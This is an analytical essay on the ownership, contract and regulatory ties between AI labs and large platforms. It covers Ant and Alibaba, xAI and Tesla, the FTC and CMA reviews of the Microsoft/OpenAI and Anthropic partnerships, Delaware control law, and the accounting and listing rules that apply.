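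The licence was also worse than shares in other ways. It gave Alibaba no votes, and if Ant spent its whole profit on attracting new users, Alibaba would receive nothing that year, whereas a shareholder would own part of the larger business that resulted. Alibaba's income from the arrangement fell sharply in the year to March 2019, when Ant was spending heavily to win customers. The 2014 agreement partly addressed this problem by giving Alibaba a claim on Ant's value if Ant listed its shares. Alibaba could then take a one-off payment of up to 37.5 percent of that value or keep the profit share indefinitely.

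A share of profit also distorts decisions less than a share of sales does. Suppose a new product brings in 100 and costs 85. If the licensee owes 37.5 percent of profit, it pays 5.6 and keeps 9.4, so it launches the product. If it owes 20 percent of sales, as OpenAI reportedly does to Microsoft, it pays 20 and loses 5, so it drops the product, even though launching it would have made the two companies 15 better off together. But a profit share requires the licensor to trust the licensee's accounts, because the licensee decides how much to spend. Alibaba could watch Ant fairly closely, but a platform might find it harder to check the costs of a lab run by people it barely knows.

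In September 2019 Alibaba exchanged the profit share for a 33 percent stake in Ant. It transferred to Ant some of the intellectual property it had been licensing and used Ant's payments for that property to buy the shares, so neither side needed much cash. In the example, Alibaba's yearly share of the profit would fall by about RMB340 million, but it would gain votes and a share of any rise in Ant's value.

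The exchange removed a payment that would have come out of Ant's profits before any other shareholder was paid, which mattered because Ant wanted to sell shares to the public. Ant also came to own technology it had previously licensed, so the two companies became tied more by ownership and less by licence.

Chinese regulators stopped Ant's share sale in November 2020, days before trading was due to begin, and ordered the company to restructure. Alibaba and Ant ended their data-sharing agreement in July 2022. Ma gave up voting control of Ant in January 2023, while Alibaba kept its stake. Much of the later separation therefore came from government pressure rather than the 2019 exchange.

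### xAI and the companies around Musk

Musk announced xAI in July 2023. The company trained its chatbot, Grok, partly on posts from X, formerly Twitter, and offered it to X's paying users. An unrelated lab would have had to negotiate for access to the posts and the users, and X could have demanded better terms once the lab depended on them. xAI had little reason to fear this while Musk controlled both companies. In March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt.

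Tesla was different because it is a listed company in which Musk is the largest shareholder but holds far less than a majority. It also develops AI, for self-driving cars and robots. In January 2024, when he held about 13 percent of Tesla, Musk wrote on X that he would be uncomfortable making it a leader in AI without about 25 percent of the votes, and would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. This was an open threat to withhold something Tesla needed. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him roughly that share of the votes, which the board had recommended as a way to keep him. He might have received a large award anyway, but the board must have been aware of the threat.

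Tesla's other shareholders worried because someone with stakes in two companies can gain when value moves between them. An owner of 15 percent of a carmaker and 50 percent of an AI start-up loses $15 million and gains $50 million if $100 million of value moves from the carmaker to the start-up. The value can move without a contract between the companies, and the carmaker's chief executive may even believe that the start-up will make better use of it.

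Some shareholders alleged that this had happened. In June 2024 CNBC, citing internal Nvidia emails, reported that Musk had told the chipmaker to send X 12,000 of the AI processors that Tesla had reserved. Tesla was to receive chips from X's later orders in exchange, so by this account its chips were delayed rather than lost. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on and that they would have sat in a warehouse. If so, the delay did Tesla little harm. Testing his answer would require knowing when Tesla's data centre in Texas was ready and whether Tesla had other space.

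A pension fund and other Tesla shareholders sued that month in Delaware. They alleged that Musk had breached his duties to Tesla by starting a competing AI company and moving staff and resources to it, and asked the court to make him hand over his stake in xAI. Musk had already responded to one of the complaints about staff by saying that an engineer who moved from Tesla would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. That may well be true, since AI researchers had plenty of offers, but it doesn't explain why Tesla's chief executive should benefit from the engineer's departure.

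In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that xAI had discussed letting Tesla use its models in return for a share of Tesla's revenue. Musk called the report inaccurate. He said that Tesla had learned a lot from talking to xAI's engineers but had no need to license anything. If the engineers shared useful knowledge free of charge, Tesla also benefited from the relationship, which the lawsuit's account leaves out.

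Tesla's shareholders held a non-binding vote in November 2025 on whether the company should invest in xAI. More voted for the idea than against it, but many abstained. In January 2026, Tesla disclosed that it had agreed to invest about $2 billion, on what it said were the same terms as other investors in the round. It had also signed a framework agreement with xAI for assessing possible AI projects together. Matching outside investors' terms is a reasonable protection against overpaying for the shares, but it doesn't help in judging the framework agreement, because no outside investor signed a comparable one.

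Days later, in February, SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's investors would own 20 percent of the combined company. At those values, Tesla's $2 billion would be about 0.16 percent of it. The AI start-up that Tesla had agreed to work with would now belong to a much larger rocket company. A change-of-control clause might have let Tesla reconsider, but Tesla hadn't published the agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had one.

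The valuation mattered a good deal to SpaceX's other shareholders. If xAI was really worth $150 billion, the combined company was worth $1.15 trillion, and the 80 percent that went to SpaceX's shareholders was worth $920 billion. They would have lost $80 billion to xAI's investors. An investor who owned the same percentage of both companies would have lost nothing, whatever the price. Musk had the most power over the price because he controlled SpaceX's votes, but his large stakes in both companies meant he had much less to gain or lose from it than an investor who held only one.

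The evidence on xAI is less settled than that on Ant. Tesla's disclosures are reliable on the amount it invested. The emails CNBC saw are good evidence of what Nvidia's staff understood, but they don't show what Tesla lost. The lawsuit and Musk's posts are partisan accounts from opposing sides.

### Who could refuse, and for whom they negotiated

| | DeepMind | Ant | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse | Google, as sole owner | Ma, who controlled Ant, and Alibaba, which owned the technology | Tesla's board, on Tesla's side; Musk controlled SpaceX, X and xAI |
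| Who negotiated for the more exposed side | DeepMind's founders, who were still owed money from the sale | Yahoo and SoftBank, for Alibaba's shareholders | Tesla's directors, whose chief executive also ran xAI |
| What happened to the separation | Google refused it, then merged the lab with its own | It went further, partly under government pressure | It ended when SpaceX bought xAI |

In 2011 the weaker side was Alibaba's outside shareholders rather than the spin-out, because they had lost Alipay and had to bargain with Jack Ma, who controlled it. They still did best of the weaker parties, partly because Yahoo and SoftBank had large stakes in Alibaba and none in Alipay's new owner, which gave them a strong reason to fight for a high percentage. Ma also still needed them as partners in Alibaba.

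DeepMind had nobody in that position. Hoffman was willing to put up money, but he owned nothing Google needed and couldn't block its plans. The politicians and academics who agreed to join the planned board would have had no power until Google agreed to create the board. If Google had sold outside investors even a quarter of DeepMind in 2014, along with a right to approve major changes, the founders might have had an ally when Google took over the health unit or merged the lab with Google Brain. But the founders would also have had to satisfy those investors before they could leave.

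Tesla's outside shareholders owned most of the company, but their vote on investing in xAI was only advisory. Tesla's independent directors could have refused the investment. The strongest evidence that they bargained hard would be a record of terms they rejected or changed. For example, they might have negotiated a smaller stake, a right to leave the framework agreement if xAI changed hands, or a rule on which company gets scarce chips first.

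## What competition authorities found when they read the contracts

Tesla's shareholders would need a record of the terms its directors rejected, but companies usually keep such records private. Competition authorities can obtain some of them by ordering a company to hand over its contracts, side letters and internal emails. Since late 2023, authorities in the United States and Britain have requested such documents from the largest AI partnerships. They must protect business secrets, so they have redacted much of what they read, but they have disclosed powers that the companies hadn't announced and a few occasions when a platform's power affected what a lab did.

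### The American study

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it demand information for a study even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to supply their agreements, show how far each influenced its partner's decisions on products, prices and staff, and hand over papers on exclusivity prepared for senior managers since 2022. They sent material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

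Staff had to combine or anonymise what they learned, which is why many findings refer to "at least one" partnership. A reader often can't tell whether a clause binds OpenAI or Anthropic, or how many of the clauses bind the same lab. Staff also took no evidence from labs or cloud companies outside the three partnerships.

The study mostly confirmed press reports about ownership. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and more than one partnership shared revenue. Some companies acknowledged in their documents that the platform might one day buy the lab outright, though others were less keen on the idea.

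At least one platform's executives could advise the lab's management, and at least one platform received advance notice of important decisions. Staff noted that some platforms had used such rights more than others. Influence could also come through individuals. Reid Hoffman, who had earlier pledged money for an independent DeepMind, sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

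The most restrictive term that staff described concerns new models. In at least one partnership, the lab couldn't release a new model through its own API before launching it on the platform's cloud, or offer its direct customers a substantially better one. One platform wanted equal treatment on features, prices, marketing and the commission paid to sales staff. A lab under such terms can still sell directly, but it can't use its best model to draw customers away from the platform, which makes it harder to build its own sales channel.

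#### Investment that comes back as revenue

Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment. It promised Google at least $3 billion, slightly more than the $2.55 billion Google had reportedly invested. Suppose a platform invests $4 billion, the lab spends all of it on the platform's cloud, and each dollar of cloud service costs the platform 60 cents to provide. The platform then pays $2.4 billion for shares that would cost an ordinary investor $4 billion. The saving is smaller if the lab would have bought the same computing anyway.

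FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked. One platform listed the cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. At least one cloud company had said publicly that the two were separate deals negotiated by different teams.

Another platform wrote that it could resell the computing equipment or use it internally if its lab ran out of money. That weakens the lab's bargaining position, because a data centre full of AI chips has plenty of other customers when chips are scarce. The press owner in Klein and colleagues' example, by contrast, had sunk money into a machine that was worth much less to anyone else.

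#### Engineers, sales figures and methods

Companies in at least one partnership could place engineers in each other's teams, and one respondent called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one platform saw weekly revenue trends and customer numbers for its partner lab's own API. The FTC didn't report whether the platforms had promised, as Carnegie Mellon does, to use such information only to monitor and enforce the contract.

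At least one platform could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A platform also described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. If a platform learns enough from a lab to replace it, the lab gains less leverage by threatening to leave, and it may have improved the platform's alternatives to the partnership without being paid for it.

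Labs also got information from the platforms, along with help from the platforms' engineers, discounts larger than some the platforms advertised, and a say in the design of new chips. The study doesn't show whether the labs got a fair price, because staff didn't examine the discounts other large customers had negotiated.

### Possible harms and the dissent

In a separate part of the report, staff listed "areas to watch": a platform might favour its partner when computing is scarce, the contracts might make it too expensive for a lab to leave, and the platform might use what it learned to compete with the lab. Staff did not find that any of this had harmed competition, and said that assessing such harm was beyond the study's scope.

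Staff had some evidence for each concern. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed AI chips for short periods, although a general shortage would have the same effect without any favouritism. To show that leaving a platform is difficult, staff pointed out that OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019 and that a note in its public code still mentioned the move 17 months later. The note is weak evidence of how long the whole move took, because it comes from a single project. A respondent's internal paper also mentioned the risk of platforms "cloning" their partners' research.

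All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, but two objected to the section on possible harms. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) welcomed the account of the contracts but argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He said the Commission shouldn't publish speculation, and advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He feared hasty regulation could strangle AI or drive it abroad, but also wanted the Commission to stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

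Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his statement and added, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between platforms and labs restrict what consumers can say or see.

Ferguson's objection is convincing where staff discuss other labs, because they had no evidence from those labs, but less so on the cost of leaving. A lab that has committed to spend billions of dollars with a platform will find it more expensive to leave, regardless of what happens in the rest of the industry, and staff could see that from the contracts alone.

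### When Britain can review a partnership

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block a deal only if it counts as a merger, which means one company must have gained enough influence over another. The deal must also be large enough, measured by the target's UK sales or the two companies' combined share of some UK market. For a completed deal, the CMA normally has four months to act after the deal closes or the important facts become public, whichever is later.

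The lowest level of influence that can trigger a review is material influence, the ability to affect another company's commercial policy without being able to decide it. The two higher levels are de facto control, the ability to decide that policy in practice, and a controlling interest. A company with material influence can trigger a new review by gaining control.

A company can gain material influence over another through a contract, as well as through votes and board seats. For AI labs, the CMA asks whether a computing or distribution agreement makes the lab so dependent on the platform that the platform can influence the lab's policy. Campaigners wanted the CMA to apply this test broadly. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression group, submitted a paper arguing that the large companies had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny".

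### What Microsoft's influence over OpenAI changed

The CMA began looking at Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return, and reached its decision fifteen months later. The decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), is probably the best public evidence of a platform using its contractual power over an AI lab, although many of the important words are redacted.

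OpenAI gave the CMA two different accounts. It first claimed that Microsoft didn't have even material influence over it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs", and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its power. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's approval, so it had a reason to make Microsoft look powerful to a regulator. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019, an admission that carried little risk because the CMA could no longer act on it.

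The internal documents, which are more reliable than either company's account, showed that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. Some of this evidence dates from the months before the January 2023 investment, when OpenAI was working towards its $100 million revenue goal.

The CMA also described three commercial plans:

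- In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration didn't go ahead.
- Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT features into its devices. Microsoft seems to have been content with a deal, and the two companies announced one in June 2024.
- In the second half of 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue a plan that the CMA has blanked out.

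The software deal is almost an example of a right changing a decision. OpenAI wanted to do something, consulted Microsoft and didn't do it, but the published version doesn't include the reason. The software company apparently built its product on OpenAI's API instead. Because the API ran only on Azure, Microsoft would still have earned something from it.

The evidence on computing is more direct. The CMA redacted what Microsoft did, but not the statement that it had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. OpenAI supplied part of this evidence, but the CMA also cited a Microsoft document from July 2023.

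Other evidence suggested that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was limited. Microsoft never used its right under the 2019 and 2021 agreements to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers and raised money from new investors. The CMA considered Microsoft an influential participant in the November 2023 crisis, but not the driver of events.

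#### Too early, then too late

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but didn't control it, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership. Microsoft's influence dated from 2019, and the time limit for reviewing it had passed. Only a move from influence to control would have counted as a new merger.

The CMA decided in 2019 that the original deal didn't merit an investigation, since AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft sent the CMA a note about the much larger 2023 investment, the regulator decided not to investigate because Microsoft probably had material influence already. A platform that gains influence over a lab before the lab has any products may therefore never face a review, however valuable the lab becomes.

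The result also depended on timing. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. The CMA put particular weight on changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft. The inquiry may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen its terms, but OpenAI also wanted far more computing capacity and had other companies ready to pay for it, so the change might well have happened anyway.

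TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure to support economic growth had guided the CMA. The CMA acknowledged that no clear line separates material influence from control, so it had room for judgement. The January changes gave it a non-political reason to end its review.

### One lab with two platforms

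Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google were looser. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes a $4 billion investment through notes convertible into non-voting shares. Amazon became Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's chips. Anthropic also promised to keep offering its models through Amazon's cloud and licensed them for use in Amazon's products. The computing, distribution and licensing arrangements were all non-exclusive.

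Amazon also had the right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. It disclosed this to the CMA in April 2024, in reply to an official letter. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* mentions a further right to be told if Anthropic might change hands, so that Amazon would have time to make a counteroffer. As described, this right doesn't oblige Anthropic to accept Amazon's bid, but it could still deter other buyers, much as a right of first refusal does.

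The CMA did not decide whether all this amounted to material influence. Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold that then applied, and the CMA found no UK market in which the two companies together had a 25 percent share. It redacted the share of Anthropic's computing that came from Amazon in 2023, which was the most useful figure for judging dependence.

The CMA did reach a view on Google's influence over Anthropic. According to the law firm Weil, it found that the influence was not material, mainly because the computing and distribution agreements weren't exclusive. That reasoning fits Grossman and Hart's model, in which a second supplier strengthens a lab's position even if the lab stays with the first. Amazon and Google each served as Anthropic's alternative to the other.

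Anthropic would still have to adapt code written for Amazon's chips before running it on other chips, but it has kept adding suppliers. In October 2025 it arranged to use up to a million of Google's AI chips, and a month later it committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

Mistral, a French lab, was an easier case. Microsoft provided computing, sold Mistral's models through Azure and made a loan that could convert into shares. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* puts the potential stake at less than 1 percent. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* compares this with Amazon's purchase of 16 percent of the delivery company Deliveroo in 2019. Amazon also got a board seat and supplied Deliveroo's cloud computing, and the authority considered this enough influence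 to justify a review.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A platform can also hire a lab's leaders and many of its staff, and pay to license its technology, without buying the company, which continues to exist. The FTC staff mention three such deals from 2024: Microsoft's with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept, and Google's with Character.AI. Mustafa Suleyman had started Inflection after leaving DeepMind and Google, and Microsoft put him in charge of its consumer AI.

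Character.AI was a staff-founded spin-out that Noam Shazeer started after leaving Google in frustration. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him and other former staff back. The deal also gave Google a licence to the technology they had built, and Character.AI continued without Shazeer.

Google did something similar in July 2025 with Windsurf, which made a coding tool. After OpenAI's plan to buy the company fell through, Google paid about $2.4 billion to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers and to take a non-exclusive licence.

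A job offer of this kind gives a lab's founders an attractive alternative to staying. If they accept, employees who don't receive an offer can be left at a company that has lost most of what made it valuable, and the lab's board may have little power to prevent this.

In September 2024 the CMA decided that hiring people could count as a merger. Microsoft had taken on nearly all of Inflection's team, along with its know-how and a licence, and the CMA found that together these were enough of a business to qualify. It cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much.

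Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also treated the Inflection deal as a merger but found that it couldn't review it, because Inflection did too little business in Germany. In November 2023, it had similarly found that it couldn't review Microsoft's involvement in OpenAI, because OpenAI had no substantial German business when Microsoft first gained influence in 2019.

The European Commission looks for control, a higher standard than material influence. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would avoid a formal EU investigation because it fell short of a takeover. The Commission considered the Inflection deal a merger, but the deal was below its size thresholds. Several national authorities had asked it to step in, but withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission couldn't accept cases those authorities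 had no power to review themselves.

| Deal | CMA decision | Finding on influence | Why the CMA took it no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Tiny potential stake and too little dependence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Hiring and licence counted as a merger | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Too small in the UK |
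| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Agreements were not exclusive |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | High material influence, but not control | The influence dated from 2019 |

### Changes to the British rules

Some of these cases might go differently now. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to review a deal if one company has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million in UK sales, and the other has some connection to the UK. The companies no longer need to compete with each other, and the smaller one can have very low sales. A large cloud company's partnership with a new lab could meet that test, though the CMA would still have to find material influence and act in time.

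In July 2025, a CMA inquiry group on cloud computing recommended that the CMA consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft, partly because customers found it hard to switch providers. Rules that made switching cheaper would reduce a lab's exit cost, and no one would have to show that a particular partnership was a merger. In early 2026, however, the government began consulting on changes meant to make it more predictable when the CMA can review a deal, including a clearer test for material influence. Depending on its wording, that test could exclude some of the contractual influence that the CMA found at OpenAI.

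### Effects on research and safety

The authorities focused on commercial policy, so they learned much less about research. The CMA noted that OpenAI decides which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI also told the CMA that it alone divides its resources among research, safety work and products, but it made that claim while it was still arguing that Microsoft had no material influence over it.

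A platform can reduce how much research a lab does without having any say in which projects the lab chooses. Suppose a lab expects 100 units of computing and plans to use 60 for paying customers and 40 for research, including safety work. If the platform delivers only 80 and the lab still uses 60 for customers, research falls by half. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of computing to put significant pressure on OpenAI, but it published nothing on whether OpenAI had delayed or dropped any experiments.

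The rule on releasing models could affect safety too. A lab might want to offer a powerful new model to a few of its own customers for a month, to see how people misuse it, before selling it more widely. If the lab must launch on the platform's cloud at the same time, it may have to release the model to more people from the start or hold it back from everyone. The effect depends on whether a small trial counts as a release, which the FTC staff didn't explain.

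In its orders, the FTC asked about product launches, prices and staffing, but not separately about safety testing. An outsider could use public release dates to check whether a lab's models reach its own API and its partner's cloud on the same day, but the dates wouldn't show whether the lab had wanted to start with a smaller group.

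## When the law treats a contract as control

The CMA's finding that Microsoft influenced OpenAI without controlling it decided only whether the CMA could review their partnership. A judge hearing a shareholder's lawsuit, an accountant preparing Microsoft's annual report and an official enforcing an AI safety law would each apply a different test to the same contracts, and could reach different answers. The answers matter because a company that controls a lab may owe loyalty to the lab's other shareholders, have to add the lab's debts to its own accounts, or bring the lab under safety rules that would not otherwise apply to it.

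### Running the business and controlling the board

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other American AI companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what a large shareholder owes the others. Shareholders may normally vote in their own interest, but one that controls the company owes a duty of loyalty to it and its other shareholders. If a controlling shareholder makes a deal with the company and someone sues, the shareholder may have to prove that the price and the negotiations were fair.

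KKR Financial Holdings depended almost entirely on the investment firm KKR, which had created it. It had no employees or offices of its own, and a KKR affiliate ran it day to day under a management contract. Ending that contract without cause at the end of 2012 would have cost four times the average yearly fee, or $252.6 million, and the company had only $221.9 million in cash. KKR owned less than 1 percent of the company's shares. When KKR agreed to buy the company for about $2.6 billion, some shareholders sued, arguing that KKR already controlled it.

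Bouchard (2014), who then headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, dismissed the claim in *In re KKR Financial Holdings LLC Shareholder Litigation*. He accepted that KKR's affiliate ran the business, but held that the test was whether KKR controlled the board. KKR had too few votes to remove the directors, and the shareholders hadn't identified any right KKR had to appoint directors or veto their decisions. The contract probably deterred other buyers, but Bouchard answered that every contract limits a company's options and that shareholders knew about this one when they bought their shares. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld his decision, including on control, according to Gibbons Law Alert.

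A cloud company that supplied all of a lab's computing but had no power over its directors would be in much the same position as KKR.

Four years later, another judge of the same court found that the investment firm Georgetown had controlled Basho Technologies, a database start-up, partly through contract rights. Basho needed new money every year or so. In 2012 Georgetown bought most of a class of shares whose holders could block Basho from issuing new shares that ranked equal to or above theirs. Georgetown's head, Chester Davenport, who sat on Basho's board, wrote that this made his firm Basho's "sole life line".

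Georgetown then obstructed offers from four other investors, including one for $10 million, and delayed payments under its own loan to Basho. When Basho was nearly out of cash, Georgetown gave the board less than 20 hours to accept a financing that handed it outright control. Basho never recovered, and its shares became worthless.

In *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, Laster (2018) held that Georgetown controlled Basho for the purposes of the disputed financing, although Georgetown didn't yet have a majority of the votes. He ordered Georgetown and Davenport to pay about $17.5 million, plus another $2.8 million for how they ran Basho afterwards. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment (*Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC*, 2019).

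Laster added that using its consent right alone would not have made Georgetown a controller. Georgetown had also misled people about the negotiations, interfered with Basho's managers and influenced Basho's bank. He thought a right to block new shares would matter much less at a company that was profitable or could borrow.

An AI lab that can't train without a platform's chips needs them much as Basho needed cash, and Laster listed being a key supplier among the possible sources of control. Under this reasoning, a platform would run a real risk of being treated as a controller if it blocked other suppliers, slowed its own deliveries and then demanded new terms. Simply enforcing its exclusivity clause probably wouldn't create that risk.

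Both judges also discussed a 2006 case about At Home, an early internet company. The cable companies Cox and Comcast together owned 17.1 percent of it, could veto its board's actions and were its only significant customers. The court let the claim that they controlled At Home go forward, but didn't finally decide whether they did. At Home is a better match for an AI lab than KKR Financial or Basho, because Cox and Comcast's power combined a modest stake, a veto and a commercial relationship.

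### Delaware's one-third line

Delaware's legislature changed the rules in March 2025. A year earlier the Court of Chancery had found that Elon Musk controlled Tesla's decision on his own pay despite his minority stake. Tesla moved its legal home to Texas, and other companies threatened to leave. (The Supreme Court reversed the pay ruling in December 2025.) The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) defines a controlling stockholder as someone who has at least one of the following:

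- a majority of the votes;
- a right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board;
- at least a third of the votes and the power to manage the business, which together amount to the same power as a majority.

The statute also gives controllers an easier way to protect a deal from lawsuits. They generally need approval from either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. A controller that buys out everyone else needs both, unless it can show that the deal is fair.

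A parent with 20 percent of the votes can't meet the third test, however much computing it supplies. Lawyers disagree about what follows from that, and Bishop, Grace and Nili (2026), in *Influence Without Control*, describe two readings. On the narrow reading, the definition determines only who may use the new protections, so a court could still find that a smaller shareholder had control under older cases such as *Basho*. The smaller shareholder would then be worse off, because a controller with 35 percent could protect an ordinary deal with one kind of approval, while a controller with 20 percent would need both. On the broad reading, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes and no right to choose the board is never a controller.

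The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock defend the narrow reading. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls their claim "jaw-dropping". The statute has wording that supports each side. The definitions apply "for purposes of this section", which favours Kahan and Rock, but another clause provides that "no person shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" unless they meet the definition.

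Later rulings lean slightly towards the broad reading. In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a constitutional challenge to the new protections and to their use for past deals. The case concerned a majority shareholder, so the court didn't have to interpret the one-third line, but it described the definition as redirecting how courts had developed the idea of control. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) reports a ruling by Vice Chancellor Lori Will that a neighbouring clause, on directors' independence, applies beyond its own section. If judges treat the definition of control the same way, other shareholders will probably lose the claim that succeeded against Georgetown, at least where the investor has less than a third of the votes.

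They would still have some protection. Davenport owed duties as a director, whatever his firm's status, and so would anyone a platform put on a lab's board. The statute also preserves claims against a shareholder that knowingly helps directors breach their duties.

*Contract Rights and Control* (2025) identifies a gap in the definition, which concentrates on the power to elect directors even though another Delaware provision lets a company give a shareholder direct authority over management by contract. A platform with 20 percent of the votes could require its consent for every model release and be no closer to meeting the definition. Delaware is also inconsistent about the threshold. As Laster noted, its takeover law presumes control at 20 percent unless someone proves otherwise.

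### When a parent must put a lab in its accounts

A parent that controls a company has to consolidate it, which means adding all of its revenue, costs, assets and debts to the parent's own. A majority of the votes normally gives the parent control, but American and international accounting standards can require consolidation without a majority.

Under the international standard, IFRS 10, a parent must consolidate a company if it has power over the activities that most affect the company's results, its own returns depend on those results, and it can use that power to change those returns. American accountants apply a similar test to a "variable interest entity". One kind is a company whose shareholders haven't put in enough capital to run it without further support, which could easily describe a young AI lab. Whoever directs the entity's most important activities must consolidate it, even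 if they own no shares, if they also stand to bear losses or receive gains that could be significant to the entity.

Chinese internet groups have relied on such rules for years. China restricts foreign ownership in parts of the industry, so groups such as Baidu sign contracts with companies that Chinese individuals own on paper. The contracts give the group the companies' profits, control over their main decisions and usually the owners' votes. The group then consolidates the companies in its accounts. KKR's management contract left the choice of directors to the shareholders, so the difference in outcome comes partly from the contracts and not only from accountants being less strict than judges.

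For an AI lab, the important activities are probably choosing what to train, when to release it and how to sell it. IFRS 10 treats a company's reliance on another for critical technology or supplies as possible evidence of power, but economic dependence alone isn't enough. A sole computing supplier wouldn't have to consolidate a lab merely because the lab couldn't operate without it. It might have to if it also approved the research plan and took most of the profit through a licence.

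A lower test, significant influence, covers a company that can take part in another's policy decisions without controlling them. Both sets of standards presume significant influence at 20 percent of the votes. An investor with fewer votes may still have it through, for example, a board seat or the lab's dependence on its technology. The investor then normally uses the equity method and reports only its share of the lab's profit or loss. If a lab lost $500 million in a year, a parent with 20 percent would report a $100 million loss.

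Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's losses instead of consolidating OpenAI, which would put all of OpenAI's costs and debts in Microsoft's accounts. That share reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the three months to September 2025. A parent that wants to avoid consolidation has a reason to leave the main decisions with the lab's own board, which could give the lab some real freedom. The same incentive could also lead the parent to give its instructions informally.

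### Hong Kong's rules for spin-outs and their parents

A company listed in Hong Kong needs the stock exchange's permission to list part of its business separately. Under Practice Note 15, the exchange's rules on spin-offs, the new company must be able to operate independently of its parent. It needs its own management and must handle essential administration without the parent's support, though the two may share some secretarial services. Their businesses must be clearly distinct, and the parent must keep enough of a business to justify its own listing.

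The exchange can waive parts of the rules, and it waived the requirement to offer Kunlunxin's shares to Baidu's shareholders. Baidu's *Proposed Spin-off and Separate Listing of Kunlunxin* cites Kunlunxin's small size and the fact that American law would have forced Kunlunxin to register a public offering in the United States as well. The share-offer requirement protects the parent's shareholders, so waiving it doesn't make the spin-out less independent.

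Under these rules, an independent spin-out can still trade with its parent, but their deals are connected transactions, meaning deals between a listed company and a party linked to it. Connected parties include directors and anyone with at least 10 percent of the votes. For a continuing arrangement such as a computing contract, the listed company must have a written agreement, normally for no more than three years, and set an annual cap on its value. The company's independent directors and auditors review the arrangement every year.

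The exchange measures a deal against the listed company's assets, revenue and market value, among other things. With some exceptions for small amounts, the rules are:

| Largest percentage | What the listed company must do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 percent | Nothing further |
| 0.1 percent to just under 5 percent | Announce the deal and report on it each year |
| 5 percent or more | Also win a vote of the shareholders who have no interest in the deal |

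When Tencent and two of Kuaishou's directors invested in Kling AI, each investment fell into the middle band. Kuaishou therefore had to announce the investments but didn't need its shareholders to vote on them.

Suppose a listed lab with a market value of HK$20 billion plans to buy computing from its parent, with a cap of HK$600 million a year. The cap is 3 percent of the lab's market value, so the lab only has to announce the deal. If it doubles the cap to 6 percent, the other shareholders must approve the deal, and the parent cannot vote. The parent then has to offer terms they will accept, which should help the lab negotiate. But if no other supplier can deliver in time, the shareholders may approve a bad contract because the lab would otherwise have no computing.

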